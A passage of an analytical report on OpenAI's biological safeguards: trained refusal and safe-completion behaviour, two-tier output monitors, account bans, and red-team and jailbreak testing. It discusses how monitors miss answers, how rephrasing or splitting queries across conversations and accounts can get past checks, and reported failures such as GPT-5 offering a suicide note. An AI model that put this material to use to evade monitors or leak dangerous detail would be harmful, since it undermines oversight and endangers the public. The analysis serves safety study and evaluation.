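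OpenAI concluded that an attacker would need to use the model persistently for weeks or months, and much of the case for release depends on this. OpenAI based the conclusion on assumptions about attackers' motives, resources and effort, which it said it would revisit as technology and politics change. For instance, more capable public models or more laboratories for hire could reduce the time an attacker needs.

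### Three categories of biology

OpenAI then sorted biological content into three main categories. It used the same categories to train the model, to build the monitor and to find accounts for human review.

| Category | What it covers | What the model should do | What the monitor should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weaponization | Help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use, such as evading checks on DNA orders | Refuse | Block |
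| High-risk dual use | Help that would meaningfully advance the design, modification, growth, stabilization or release of a self-replicating agent | Give no detailed, actionable help | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | General explanations that would not directly enable laboratory work | Answer | Allow |

In the example of the failing experiment with a respiratory virus, a general account of why viruses grow poorly in the laboratory is low-risk, but a specific fix that gets this virus to grow is high-risk, even if the user is developing a vaccine. OpenAI accepted this restriction on legitimate work for the general public. It planned to give customers with trusted access detailed answers to dual-use questions, but still no help with weaponization.

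OpenAI acknowledged that experts don't fully agree about dual-use research and that some high-risk content might get through as a result. It considered the risk small because its policy was cautious and more likely to block harmless content.

### From a flagged message to a banned account

OpenAI had already put a reasoning monitor on o3. For ChatGPT agent, it described a two-tier monitor that ran on all of the agent's traffic. The first tier, a topical classifier, passed anything about biology to the second, a reasoning monitor, which classified the content into one of the three categories and determined whether the user could see it.

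The system checks the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final answer. Checking tool calls is useful because the agent's searches may reveal a dangerous project before an answer does. Users could sometimes briefly see disallowed information in a summary of the agent's reasoning or actions, even if the monitor then blocked the answer. OpenAI thought these fragments were unlikely to be detailed enough to cause harm.

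Separately, OpenAI scans conversations for signs that someone is trying to create a biological threat. Automated systems and human reviewers, including experts on biological threats, decide whether to ban the account. OpenAI also tries to stop banned users from returning.

OpenAI tested this process on two days of traffic from its red-teamers. The system queued every active red-teamer for human review, and staff banned their accounts. The process worked from start to finish in this test, but red-teamers who attack a model all day are easy to notice. OpenAI did not report how long the bans took or how often the process flagged innocent researchers.

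A little evidence about enforcement in ordinary use comes from a July 2026 Wall Street Journal report that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT the previous summer how to make poisons and biological weapons. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) notes that OpenAI told the newspaper most of the questions were about poisons. A Korean account of the same investigation, *챗GPT, 생물학 무기·독극물 제조법 술술…“고교 지식만 있어도 따라 한다* (이, 2026), adds that ChatGPT gave some users detailed answers, and that OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not notify law enforcement. These reports concern ChatGPT in general, so they don't show how well the agent's monitor worked, but they suggest that OpenAI sometimes found misuse only after the user had received an answer.

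### What each figure measures

OpenAI tested the trained model and the two tiers separately, each on different material:

| Safeguard | Test material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Challenging prompts from red-teamers with relevant PhDs | 87.9% of responses safe |
| Trained model | Borderline and high-risk prompts resembling real traffic | 96.9% of responses safe |
| Topical classifier | Prompts and answers representative of real traffic | 96.0% recall, 73.7% precision |
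| Reasoning monitor | Earlier misses and borderline dual-use cases | 83.8% recall, 64.7% precision |

For the first two figures, a response counted as safe if the model refused or if it answered a dual-use question at a safely general level, so they are not refusal rates. OpenAI presents the remaining 12.1% and 3.1% as the cases that need its other safeguards. The smaller o4-mini, which OpenAI did not rate High, gave unsafe responses to 22.1% and 9.5% of the same prompts, so training had improved considerably.

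The topical classifier catches 96% of biology content partly because OpenAI set its threshold to catch at least 95%. In exchange, OpenAI accepted that about a quarter of what the classifier passed on would concern something else. The 96% covers all biology content, most of it harmless, so it doesn't measure how much dangerous content the classifier catches.

OpenAI chose hard examples to test the reasoning monitor, and biology experts labeled them all. Some were successful jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed, and others lay on the border between high-risk and low-risk dual use. The monitor's recall on this set was 83.8%, and it was probably higher on ordinary dangerous requests. The o3 monitor caught 98.7% of a different set, so the two figures don't show that the reasoning monitor was worse.

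This time OpenAI also published the monitor's precision. About 35% of the items the monitor flagged in this test were acceptable, which OpenAI described as a tradeoff for catching as many dangerous ones as possible. The share could be quite different in real traffic, where a far larger share of the biology is harmless rather than borderline.

### Multiplying the figures

It is tempting to combine these results into one failure rate for the whole system. To block a dangerous answer, the topical classifier must recognize it as biology and the reasoning monitor must then recognize it as dangerous. If their errors are independent, the recall of the two tiers together is:

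0.960 × 0.838 ≈ 0.804

The monitoring would then miss about 19.6% of dangerous answers. A dangerous answer reaches the user only if the model also fails, so the final step is to multiply the model's failure rate by this miss rate:

- For the red-teamers' prompts, 0.121 × 0.196 ≈ 0.024, or about one request in 42.
- For the prompts resembling real traffic, 0.031 × 0.196 ≈ 0.006, or about one in 165.

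Neither result is a real estimate of how often the system fails, because the calculation requires the monitor's recall on the answers that the model got wrong, and OpenAI measured recall on other examples. The topical classifier's figure has the same problem. A protocol for growing a pathogen is easier to recognize as biology than a passing remark about a houseplant, so the classifier may catch nearly all dangerous content unless an attacker disguises the subject.

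Correlated failures would be a problem even if every figure came from the same set of requests. Correlation between the two tiers' failures makes little difference, since their combined recall would have to lie between 79.8% and 83.8%. Correlation between the model's failures and the monitoring's matters much more. The share of requests that succeed could be anywhere from zero, if the monitoring caught every dangerous answer the model gave to the red-teamers, to 12.1%, if it missed them all. That upper limit is about five times the figure above.

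The real overlap could be higher or lower than the independent estimate. A prompt that hides its purpose well may mislead both the model and the monitor. OpenAI later tried to reduce this problem by training the two separately for GPT-6 Astra. But the monitor has several chances to detect a dangerous request, because it also checks the user's messages and the tool calls.

The calculation also covers only one request, but OpenAI expects attackers to make many. Suppose red-teamers send 1,000 requests and the failures are independent. The model gives 121 dangerous answers, the monitoring blocks 97 of them, and 24 get through. The monitoring would block an attacker about four times for every dangerous answer they received, which gives OpenAI a reasonable chance to ban the account. But about one attacker in five would get a dangerous answer before the monitoring blocked one.

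OpenAI could replace this arithmetic with a direct measurement. It would send one set of attacks through the finished system and count the dangerous answers that reached attackers and the blocks each attacker triggered before getting one.

### Attacks on the whole system

The closest OpenAI came to such a test was a campaign by 16 experienced red-teamers with PhDs relevant to biosafety. They attacked a pre-release version that had both the trained behavior and early monitors. Of their 179 submissions, they considered 110 unsafe, and another 25 were complaints about over-refusal. Sixteen submissions exceeded OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk. Before the release, OpenAI either fixed each problem or decided on review that its policy allowed the content. It did not report how many attempts the red-teamers made, so a failure rate can't be calculated.

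The UK AI Security Institute looked for universal jailbreaks, single methods that work on many different harmful requests. Over four rounds of testing, it found seven that also worked on early versions of the agent. OpenAI patched all seven and planned to give the institute the updated system for further tests.

The work continued until the release of GPT-5 in August. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the institute submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, which led to changes in the product, policy enforcement and classifier training. The institute had advantages that real attackers lack, including access to OpenAI's internal policy and the monitor's chain of thought. It judged that the safeguards became substantially stronger. Toward the end, evading the full system with a universal attack required sophisticated techniques and set off many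 moderation flags.

According to OpenAI's post, a real attacker who set off so many flags would probably be banned before finishing. That prediction is plausible but unconfirmed, because OpenAI had switched off bans during the testing.

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, tested the agent for 40 hours and found three vulnerabilities that each defeated some but not all layers of its safeguards. It judged the agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a similar way. It warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, which could be a single point of failure. FAR.AI still considered this better than checking only the final answer, because the reasoning can reveal how the model interprets the user's intent.

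### Could novices get useful help?

OpenAI also tested whether the protected agent helped people without training in biology. Contractors with backgrounds in other sciences took two one-hour quizzes about making biological weapons, one using only search engines and the other using both search engines and the agent.

| Subject of the quiz | Average score without the agent | Average score with the agent |
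|---|---|---|
| Abrin, a plant toxin | 44.7% | 50.5% |
| Anthrax | 37.8% | 36.9% |

OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect, which it set at 0.6 standard deviations, and found none. The study was too small to rule out a modest effect, and the abrin scores rose by nearly six points.

A one-hour quiz is also weak evidence about an attacker who keeps trying for months. OpenAI nevertheless cited this study when it judged that there was a low risk of users building up dangerous knowledge by asking for a little more detail each time or by combining harmless answers from different sessions. A better test of that risk would give novices several weeks and let them learn from each refusal.

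### Two outside assessments

AI Lab Watch described the agent's safeguards as OpenAI's first to be "load-bearing". OpenAI could argue that earlier models weren't capable enough to be dangerous, but its argument for the agent's safety depended on the safeguards. AI Lab Watch judged them "moderately robust" and rated OpenAI's work as comparable to that of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and ahead of all other AI companies.

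The review thought the weakest assumption was that users would be unable to jailbreak the system persistently. It also doubted that bans would work, since an attacker could use several accounts. Outside red-teaming did not settle the matter, because OpenAI had fixed the vulnerabilities that testers found, and the results did not show how hard it would be to find new ones. The review also criticized OpenAI for saying almost nothing about whether its security met the standard that a High rating requires. A month later, AI Lab Watch wrote that OpenAI had published decent evidence for its classifier-based safeguards but not a complete and valid safety case.

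The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, published a much more positive assessment. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, its consultant Nikki Teran praised OpenAI for acting before it had definite evidence of danger, publishing a detailed system card, and bringing in outside testers. Teran compared the three categories of content to a traffic light.

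The two reviews disagree more about whether a long attack favors OpenAI or the attacker than about the evidence. Teran thought that an attacker who needed weeks or months would give OpenAI time to detect a pattern and intervene, while AI Lab Watch thought the attacker could use that time to find a jailbreak and open new accounts. The answer depends largely on how quickly OpenAI reacts to blocks and how well it can link one person's accounts, and OpenAI published no figures on either. Teran also left open how well the system would resist jailbreaks and how quickly OpenAI could intervene, so the favorable assessment was mainly of OpenAI's approach.

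### Applying the four tests

The order test is less clear for the agent than for earlier models. OpenAI says its monitors can block unsafe prompts as well as answers, so a monitor may act before the model has written anything. If the monitor lets the prompt through, the model's training shapes the answer, which the monitor then checks.

OpenAI writes that its protections "start with how the underlying model is trained", but adds, "we do not rely solely on this training for safety". It calls the monitoring a form of defense in depth. Its wording does not rank either safeguard above the other.

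OpenAI changed how it classified the monitor in its case for releasing the agent. The Preparedness Framework had listed automatic blocking under usage monitoring, as a response to a model that had failed to refuse. The agent's system card put the two-tier monitor under robustness, together with the model's training. OpenAI now claimed only that the model and the monitor together would prevent users from getting dangerous help, rather than that the model itself would withhold it.

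Under the release test, both safeguards were necessary. On its own, the trained model gave unsafe responses to about one in eight of the expert red-teamers' prompts, and the monitor missed about one in six hard examples. These tests were difficult, but neither result is close to the "near perfection" that OpenAI's head of safety systems had called for in Axios a month earlier.

OpenAI also explained why it could release the agent even though someone might still find a universal jailbreak. It gave three main reasons: such a jailbreak would be hard to find, OpenAI might ban anyone looking for one, and it expected to learn of public jailbreaks quickly and fix them. To help it do so, it watched social media and paid selected researchers to report jailbreaks. Bans and quick fixes are mostly system-level work, so OpenAI depended more on its systems than on the trained model for this risk.

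The topical classifier matters most in the failure test. If it misses a dangerous conversation, the user gets whatever the model writes unless OpenAI's separate scans lead to a ban in time. If the model fails, both monitor tiers and the account review are still in place. The model's training was enough about 97% of the time on prompts resembling real traffic, so the monitor was mostly a backup there. Skilled attackers got past the training about four times as often, and whether they received the answer then depended on the monitor.

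## Safe-completion training

In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which was trained with a new safety method that Yuan and colleagues call safe-completion training. It teaches a model to give the most helpful answer the safety policy allows, whereas earlier methods taught models when to refuse. The answer may be full, partial, or a refusal with useful alternatives.

Other researchers had already criticized the choice between refusing and complying. *OR-Bench* (2024), a large set of tests for over-refusal, called refusal "a false binary", because a model can respond without refusing or giving the fully harmful answer. In its system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic had also reported preferring responses that were both within its policies and more helpful. OpenAI went further by building both goals into a single training reward.

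### One question about fireworks

Yuan and colleagues' main example is a request for the electrical details needed to set off a small pyrotechnic charge from 25 meters away, including the current, battery, wiring and chance of a misfire. The request could come from someone preparing a fireworks display or someone building a bomb.

A model that must either comply or refuse has no good option when a request for a circuit design could come from a bomber or a fireworks technician. OpenAI's o3 treated such a request as benign and designed the whole circuit. Refusing would have denied a bomber the design but also left a technician without any help.

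GPT-5 declined to give specific values and explained that they could enable harmful or unsafe use. It then told the user to follow the fire codes, work under a licensed pyrotechnician, get the ignition figures from the manufacturer, and use a certified firing system. It also offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers and a circuit template without numbers.

This answer helps an honest technician less than o3's did. The loss is probably small, since a professional can consult the manufacturer's data and a supervisor. Someone who has neither no longer gets a ready-made design, although a determined person could still work one out.

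### Judging the answer instead of the user

Refusal training makes the right response depend on the user's intent, which the model has to guess. Suppose 100 people send the fireworks question in identical words and one of them wants to build a bomb. If the model answers fully, it gives the bomber a full design, and if it refuses, it turns away 99 honest people. Better judgment of intent can't solve this, because all 100 prompts are the same.

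With safe-completion training, the model's response depends instead on whether the answer itself would be too dangerous to give. All 100 people then get the same limited answer. Yuan and colleagues write that most high-risk biology questions are dual-use, so this problem often arises in biology.

A user's intent still matters when they reveal it, as in the Model Spec's example of someone who admits to building a bomb. Safe-completion training mainly changes how the model responds when the user's purpose is unclear.

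### Learning to plan a safe answer

The first training stage closely follows deliberative alignment. In one training example, a user asks whether they could pay for gum and leave the shop with earbuds hidden in their bag.

In its chain of thought, the model identifies this as a request for highly actionable help with theft, which the policy disallows. It then plans to decline, explain that stealing is wrong and has consequences, and perhaps encourage the user to obey the law. The final answer follows this plan and suggests saving up for the earbuds.

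That alternative is rather limited, but the example shows that OpenAI wants to teach the model to reason about what to put in the answer as well as whether to comply.

### The reward

In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model receives a helpfulness score *h* and a safety score *s* for each answer. The reward *r* is their product:

r = h × s

The safety score measures how well the answer complies with the policy, and more serious violations lower it further. The helpfulness score covers both direct and indirect help. An answer helps directly if it does what the user asked. When the policy rules that out, an answer can still help indirectly by explaining the refusal, warning about risks or suggesting safe alternatives.

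Invented scores between 0 and 1 show how this works for the fireworks question:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A complete circuit design | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| A refusal with advice on standards, suppliers and certified equipment | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| The same advice plus some of the specific values | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |

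The complete design and the bare refusal earn the same low reward. The model earns the highest reward by refusing the dangerous part and offering good alternatives. Adding a few of the specific values makes the answer more helpful but lowers the reward, because the safety score falls by more than the helpfulness score rises.

OpenAI calls safety a "constraint" in its announcement of the method, but the formula lets a higher helpfulness score partly offset a lower safety score. If the complete design had a safety score of 0.7, it would receive a reward of 0.70, more than the well-redirected refusal. Safety therefore acts as a constraint only if the graders give dangerous answers safety scores close to zero. In biology, if a grader treated one critical laboratory detail as a minor violation, the model could learn to include it.

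### Two comparisons

Yuan and colleagues tested the method in a controlled experiment, comparing an experimental model trained with safe completions to one trained with refusals. The experiment was designed to vary only the safety training, so it can isolate the new method's effect. They also compared GPT-5's reasoning version with o3, but those models differ in many other ways, including general ability, so this comparison can't show how much of GPT-5's improvement came from safe-completion training.

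About two-thirds of the safety-related test prompts concerned illicit activity, and the rest involved hate, erotic content or sensitive information. One automated grader classified each prompt as benign, dual-use or malicious. Other graders checked each answer against the relevant policy and rated the safe answers for helpfulness from 1 to 4. A bare refusal scored 1, general safety advice 2, a partial answer or useful alternative 3, and a full answer 4.

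The researchers also had people compare answers to 2,000 real user prompts about illicit behavior, with three to five reviewers for each comparison. The reviewers did not know which model wrote each answer and did not see OpenAI's policy.

| Measure | Safe-completion model compared with refusal model | GPT-5 compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, benign prompts | Similar | Higher |
| Safety, dual-use prompts | Higher | 9 points higher |
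| Safety, malicious prompts | Similar | 10 points higher |
| Helpfulness of safe answers, benign and dual-use prompts | Slightly higher | Higher |
| Helpfulness of safe answers, malicious prompts | More than 1 point higher | Higher |
| Answers that human reviewers considered safe | 90%, against 87% | 90%, against 85% |
| Comparisons in which reviewers found it more helpful | 53%, against 30% | 56%, against 32% |

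The controlled experiment supports OpenAI's main argument because the safety gain appeared on dual-use prompts, where guessing intent works worst. On malicious prompts, the method made answers much more helpful but not noticeably safer. The safe-completion model did slightly worse on malicious prompts about illicit activity, although Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably minor.

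The experiment therefore gives little reason to attribute GPT-5's ten-point gain on malicious prompts to safe-completion training. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the method works especially well on stronger models, which could explain the difference. To test this, OpenAI would need to train a second version of GPT-5 using refusal training and compare the two.

### What the helpfulness scores leave out

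The automated helpfulness scores cover only safe answers. If the grader rates o3's circuit design unsafe, that answer gets no helpfulness score, so the comparison leaves out what an honest technician loses when GPT-5 withholds the design. Each model's average may also cover a different set of prompts, because the two models don't always give unsafe answers to the same ones.

The human comparisons avoid both problems because reviewers judged helpfulness whether or not an answer was safe. They still picked the safe-completion model as more helpful much more often than the refusal model, with ties in 17% of comparisons. They also preferred it when asked which answer better balanced being helpful and avoiding harm. This makes the gain in helpfulness one of the better-supported results.

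These tests are less informative about deliberate attacks on the model. The human evaluation used prompts chosen at random from ordinary use, and few users spend days looking for a jailbreak.

### Fewer serious failures

An unsafe answer may reveal one detail too many or give a complete set of instructions. To measure the difference, Yuan and colleagues had another automated grader rate the harmfulness of unsafe answers as negligible, low, moderate or high, based on how bad the harm could be and how likely it was. The grader did not see OpenAI's policy.

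In both comparisons, the unsafe answers from the safe-completion model were less severe. The human reviewers found a similar pattern. The share of answers they rated clearly unsafe was 33% lower for the safe-completion model than for the refusal model, and 50% lower for GPT-5 than for o3.

One would expect this from the training. A refusal-trained model that mistakes a malicious user for an honest one may answer in full, as o3 did with the fireworks question. A model trained to leave out operational details may still include too many, but it is less likely to answer in full.

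Yuan and colleagues also tested the models on 620 prompts related to biological risk. A fully detailed answer to most of them could help someone cause harm, but others only sounded dangerous and were included to measure over-refusal. In the controlled experiment, the safe-completion model was about as safe as the refusal model and scored roughly half a point higher on helpfulness.

GPT-5 was much safer and much more helpful than o3 on the biology prompts. The grader rated the harm as moderate or high in 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's, and as high in 3.7% of GPT-5's.

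The controlled evidence suggests that safe-completion training made answers about biology more helpful and failures less severe, but not that it made failures less frequent. GPT-5 may have failed less often than o3 for other reasons, such as being a more capable model. The severity ratings are also less certain for biology than for everyday crime, because the grader had to estimate how likely the biological information was to contribute to an attack.

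### When safe answers add up

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) argued that judging each response separately underestimates the risk, because a series of individually permissible answers can together reveal harmful information.

Suppose an experiment with a dangerous virus could be failing for any of 32 reasons. The model won't name the cause, but it will answer general questions, and each answer rules out half of the remaining possibilities. After five answers, only one cause is left, and the user has found the fix even though no single answer contained it.

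Yuan and colleagues used helpfulness and severity graders that scored only the last response in a conversation. If the fifth answer looked harmless on its own, these graders would rate it as harmless.

A refusal-trained model can be at least as exposed to this problem, because it fully answers any question that looks innocent. OpenAI also tested GPT-5 on production benchmarks of difficult, multi-turn conversations, which are closer to how people use ChatGPT. These tests can reveal some problems that develop within a conversation, but not those that arise when someone spreads a project across several conversations or accounts.

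A model could learn to notice when a user's questions are converging on a dangerous answer, but only within the messages it can see. Account reviews are still needed to connect separate conversations.

### The policy sets the limit

The reward can only discourage answers that the grader marks as harmful. If the safety policy omits a danger, the model may earn a high reward for a helpful but harmful answer, which could be worse than a plain refusal.

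The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, blamed safe-completion training for failures it found in GPT-5. Futurism reported that the group judged 63 of GPT-5's 120 responses harmful, compared with 52 of 120 for the older GPT-4o. GPT-5 gave advice on hiding an eating disorder and offered to help write a fictional suicide note "in a safe and creative way", while GPT-4o refused both requests.

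MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025) reports that the group concluded safe completions prevent unsafe answers less effectively than refusals did. The suicide note fits that explanation, since a model rewarded for finding an acceptable version of a request might offer one when it should have declined.

But the test doesn't establish that safe-completion training caused the difference, because GPT-4o and GPT-5 differ in much more than their safety training. If the responses were independent, a gap of 11 between two equally safe models would also arise by chance about 15% of the time. OpenAI replied that the study didn't reflect improvements from early October, including an updated GPT-5 that was better at detecting distress.

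The same month, OpenAI introduced new tests for emotional reliance on ChatGPT and for conversations in which users show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. It built these tests around situations that its models did not yet handle well. Such a change would leave the reward formula the same, but the model could learn different behavior because the graders would penalize different answers.

In OpenAI's evaluation, the human reviewers and the severity grader both favored safe completions without being given the policy, which partly answers the objection about policy. Their judgment also has limits, since ordinary reviewers may recognize a bad answer about shoplifting but miss a dangerous detail in virology.

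Users may also disagree with the grader about what counts as help. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of people who use language models for mental health support, treats redirecting a conversation to another topic as a kind of refusal. On OpenAI's helpfulness scale, such a response can score 2 or even 3 out of 4. A person who wanted to talk about their own situation might give it 1.

### Are high-level answers safe?

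*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct independent test of high-level answers, OpenAI's default for the public in biology. The researchers used language models to help write 115 sets of prompts. Each set contains a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of the same task, plus four paraphrases of the dual-use version. They tested 20 models and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade the answers.

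They sorted the answers to dual-use prompts by how the model had responded. Outright refusals were very rare. The table shows averages across the models:

| Response to a dual-use prompt | Share of responses | Share of these judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| High-level answer to the original question | 22.0% | 58.1% |
| Concrete answer to a safer version of the question | 54.2% | 18.7% |
| Direct answer to the original question | 21.6% | 52.1% |

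High-level answers were unsafe more than half the time. Uppaal and colleagues explain that an answer without step-by-step instructions can still reveal how something works, where its weak points are or which strategy to use. GPT-5's response to the fireworks question was closer to offering a safe alternative, because it helped the user find approved equipment and professional supervision. For the failing virus experiment, a model could help the user write a report to the laboratory's biosafety officer without explaining what might be wrong with the virus culture.

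These figures don't prove that rewriting a high-level answer in this way would make it safe, because the models chose how to respond to each prompt. They may have given high-level answers mostly to the riskiest prompts and direct answers to milder ones, which would explain why high-level answers were unsafe slightly more often. A stronger test would have each model answer the same prompt in all three ways.

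On average, a model answered all five slightly different wordings of a dual-use prompt safely in only 53% of cases. Someone could therefore sometimes get dangerous help just by rephrasing the question.

The models were less consistently safe when asked to explain or troubleshoot something than when asked for a plan or procedure. Hazardous substances, including biological agents, were one of the two subjects on which they did worst. The example of the failing virus experiment is difficult on both counts, because it involves troubleshooting and a biological agent.

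OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nevertheless had the highest average utility of the 20 models, at 0.56 compared with an overall average of 0.42. Utility here means helpfulness from 0 to 1, with unsafe answers counted as 0. OpenAI's reward has a similar goal, so the result suggests that OpenAI's approach had some success even under another grader.

GPT-5.4 still gave unsafe answers to some dual-use prompts. Uppaal and colleagues then asked the model whether it should answer each of those prompts freely, limit its answer or refuse. More than half the time, it chose to limit its answer or refuse. The model seems to have been able to identify when caution was needed but failed to stay within the limit when writing its answers.

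The test has important weaknesses. Its prompts are artificial, and each is a single question, so it can't show whether individually safe answers add up to something harmful over a conversation. Human raters also disagreed about how harmful the dual-use answers were, and the automated grader's ratings differed from theirs even more. Some answers that the grader rated unsafe might comply with OpenAI's policy.

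### Other ways to combine safety and help

OpenAI found that its training improved both safety and helpfulness, but a study of agents had a different result. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) trained models on pairs of better and worse responses, using several combinations of goals. Safety and helpfulness were strongly negatively correlated across the resulting models. Training for both at once produced a different compromise between them but did not clearly improve both.

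This happened even though some of the models that supplied the training data did well on both measures. An agent could usually score well by gathering information and giving the user clear options before acting. The study used a different training method from OpenAI's and tested agents rather than written answers, so its results don't directly contradict OpenAI's. They do show that training for both goals doesn't guarantee progress on both.

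Judging only the output may also work less well for agents. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that an agent must stay within the authority its user has granted, as well as complete the task and resist manipulation. Deleting an account can be what the owner wants or a serious violation, and the action looks the same either way. Leaving out details can make a dangerous text safer, but carrying out only part of an unauthorized deletion often doesn't reduce the harm.

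Developers can encourage safe completions without retraining the model. In *ALTSTEER*, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) changed the internal activations of two small open models as the models generated answers. Their system checks whether the model's activations resemble those that usually accompany a refusal. If so, it pushes the model toward refusing at the start of the answer, then gradually shifts to pushing it toward explanations and alternatives.

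Kwon and colleagues found the second direction by comparing the model's activations when it was told to refuse briefly with its activations when it was told to explain the danger and suggest an alternative. They reported more constructive answers to harmful requests and no loss of usefulness on benign ones. They also measured how often answers with alternatives contained unsafe content, a useful check because a badly chosen alternative can itself provide dangerous help.

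Unlike OpenAI's training, this approach requires access to the model's activations while it runs.

### How training came to resemble monitoring

Safe-completion training makes model training more similar to output monitoring. Refusal training mainly taught the model which requests to turn down. In safe-completion training, the safety grader scores the answer on whether it contains dangerous content and how serious that content is. A biology monitor checks for much the same thing before a user sees the answer. Training on the grader's scores can teach the model to write a better answer, which a monitor can't do because it can mostly only block.

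When the graders used for training and monitoring are similar, training can reduce the share of dangerous answers that the monitor catches. Suppose a model would give 1,000 dangerous answers, and the training grader detects 900 of them. Training eliminates 800 of those 900 but none of the 100 that the grader misses. The grader would then detect only half of the remaining 200 dangerous answers, down from 90% before training.

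A monitor with the same blind spots would have caught 90% of the original dangerous answers but catches only 50% of the remaining ones. The rate drops because the model has stopped making many of the mistakes the monitor was good at catching, not because the monitor has become worse.

Milder failures could also be harder for a monitor to catch. A full protocol for growing a pathogen is easy to recognize as dangerous, but a mostly general answer with one overly specific detail may be close to the limit of what is allowed. As the model improves, the monitor could therefore catch a smaller share of unsafe answers, even though the ones it misses are less harmful.

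GPT-5.4 can recognize when it should limit an answer, even after failing to do so, which suggests that a separate monitor could still catch some failures that remain after training. A monitor can also check the answers that new jailbreaks produce once users have access to the model, when the training grader no longer runs.

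## GPT-5 with monitors and gpt-oss without them

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it combined safe-completion training with the two-tier biology monitor it had built for ChatGPT agent. Two days earlier, it had released gpt-oss, a pair of smaller reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI's monitors don't run on downloaded copies, so the company needed other grounds for judging gpt-oss safe to release.

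### Which GPT-5 models the biology safeguards covered

GPT-5 is a family of models. In ChatGPT, a router sends most questions to a fast model and harder ones to a slower reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking as High in biology and ran the monitor on all traffic from it and from a smaller version, gpt-5-thinking-mini. OpenAI did not list the fast model or the smallest reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking-nano, among those the monitor covered. It first treated one of its fast models as High in biology when it released GPT-5.5 Instant.

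OpenAI rated gpt-5-thinking High as a precaution, mainly to prepare for later, more capable versions. SecureBio found that a helpful-only version performed about as well as the helpful-only o3, which OpenAI had rated below High. On a long virology design task, for instance, the two scored 0.825 and 0.830.

### What changed after ChatGPT agent

OpenAI made three claims in its case for releasing GPT-5:

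- Robustness: the trained behavior and the monitor together would keep users from getting help that could cause severe harm.
- Enforcement: if both failed, OpenAI would detect the misuse and act against the account before the harm occurred.
- Access control: OpenAI's security would keep anyone from stealing a helpful-only version of the model.

For GPT-5, OpenAI used the same topical classifier and reasoning monitor as for ChatGPT agent, and republished the agent's test results instead of running new tests. The main differences were safe-completion training and the API, where developers could now use a model that OpenAI treated as High capability in biology.

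OpenAI also extended its trusted access plans to cover GPT-5. It would consider an applicant's biosafety, security and intended use before giving them a less restricted version. OpenAI was still building the program when it released GPT-5.

### Safety identifiers on the API

On the API, the person looking for a pathogen protocol may be one of the developer's users. OpenAI introduced the safety identifier with GPT-5 to tell those users apart. The identifier should stay the same for each user and is preferably a scrambled email address or internal ID, so that OpenAI receives no personal information.

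If one of a study app's 50,000 users repeatedly asks for dangerous help with biology, OpenAI may start by holding back that user's answers until extra checks finish, according to its current documentation. If an answer fails, the user sees none of it. If OpenAI is highly confident that the user has violated its policy, it blocks that user's identifier from its models completely.

Without identifiers, all the requests seem to come from the app. OpenAI would return errors and send the developer a warning email. If the requests continued, usually for seven days, OpenAI would end the app's access to GPT-5, and the other 49,999 users would lose the service too.

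The arrangement depends heavily on the developer. Identifiers are optional, although OpenAI warned in the GPT-5 card that it might revoke access from developers who declined to use them after repeated harmful requests. A blocked user can return under a new account unless the developer prevents it. Mistaken blocks are also hard to correct because OpenAI currently has no way to unblock an identifier.

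Some API customers have agreements under which OpenAI doesn't retain the model's answers. OpenAI still screens these answers for dangerous biological information and can act on what it finds, though its reviewers presumably have less history to examine. OpenAI listed the API among GPT-5's remaining risks because it can be hard to tell whether a developer or one of their users is seeking harmful information.

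### How safely the trained models answered

OpenAI tested the trained behavior with the two sets of biology prompts it had used for ChatGPT agent. The table shows the share of responses that counted as safe.

| Prompts | o3 | ChatGPT agent | gpt-5-thinking | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenging prompts from red-teamers with relevant PhDs | 82.9% | 87.9% | 92.1% | 93.6% |
| Borderline and high-risk prompts resembling real traffic | 89.9% | 96.9% | 95.7% | 96.8% |

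On the red-teamers' prompts, gpt-5-thinking gave unsafe responses 7.9% of the time, less than half as often as o3. It did slightly worse than ChatGPT agent on the prompts resembling real traffic, and worse than its smaller version on both sets. OpenAI did not report the number of prompts, so the small differences may be noise.

People comparing gpt-5-thinking with o3 saw a smaller improvement. Red-teamers who tried to get help with biological weapons judged gpt-5-thinking safer in 60% of comparisons. In another campaign, red-teamers tried to extract as much dangerous information as possible, and both models revealed similar amounts, though o3 often revealed slightly more. A prototype of the monitor was running during these campaigns, which may have narrowed the gap.

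The monitor's results are republished from ChatGPT agent, so they don't measure how well it detects GPT-5's mistakes. Safe-completion training may have made those mistakes milder and harder to detect.

### When the trained behavior failed

Outside attacks on GPT-5 provide better evidence about how the safeguards worked together. OpenAI hired 19 people with biology PhDs to look for jailbreaks through the API for ten days. They spent about 380 hours and reported 46 possible jailbreaks. Most reports contained some disallowed content, but OpenAI considered only three specific and actionable enough to help develop a weapon. It concluded that the monitor would have blocked all three.

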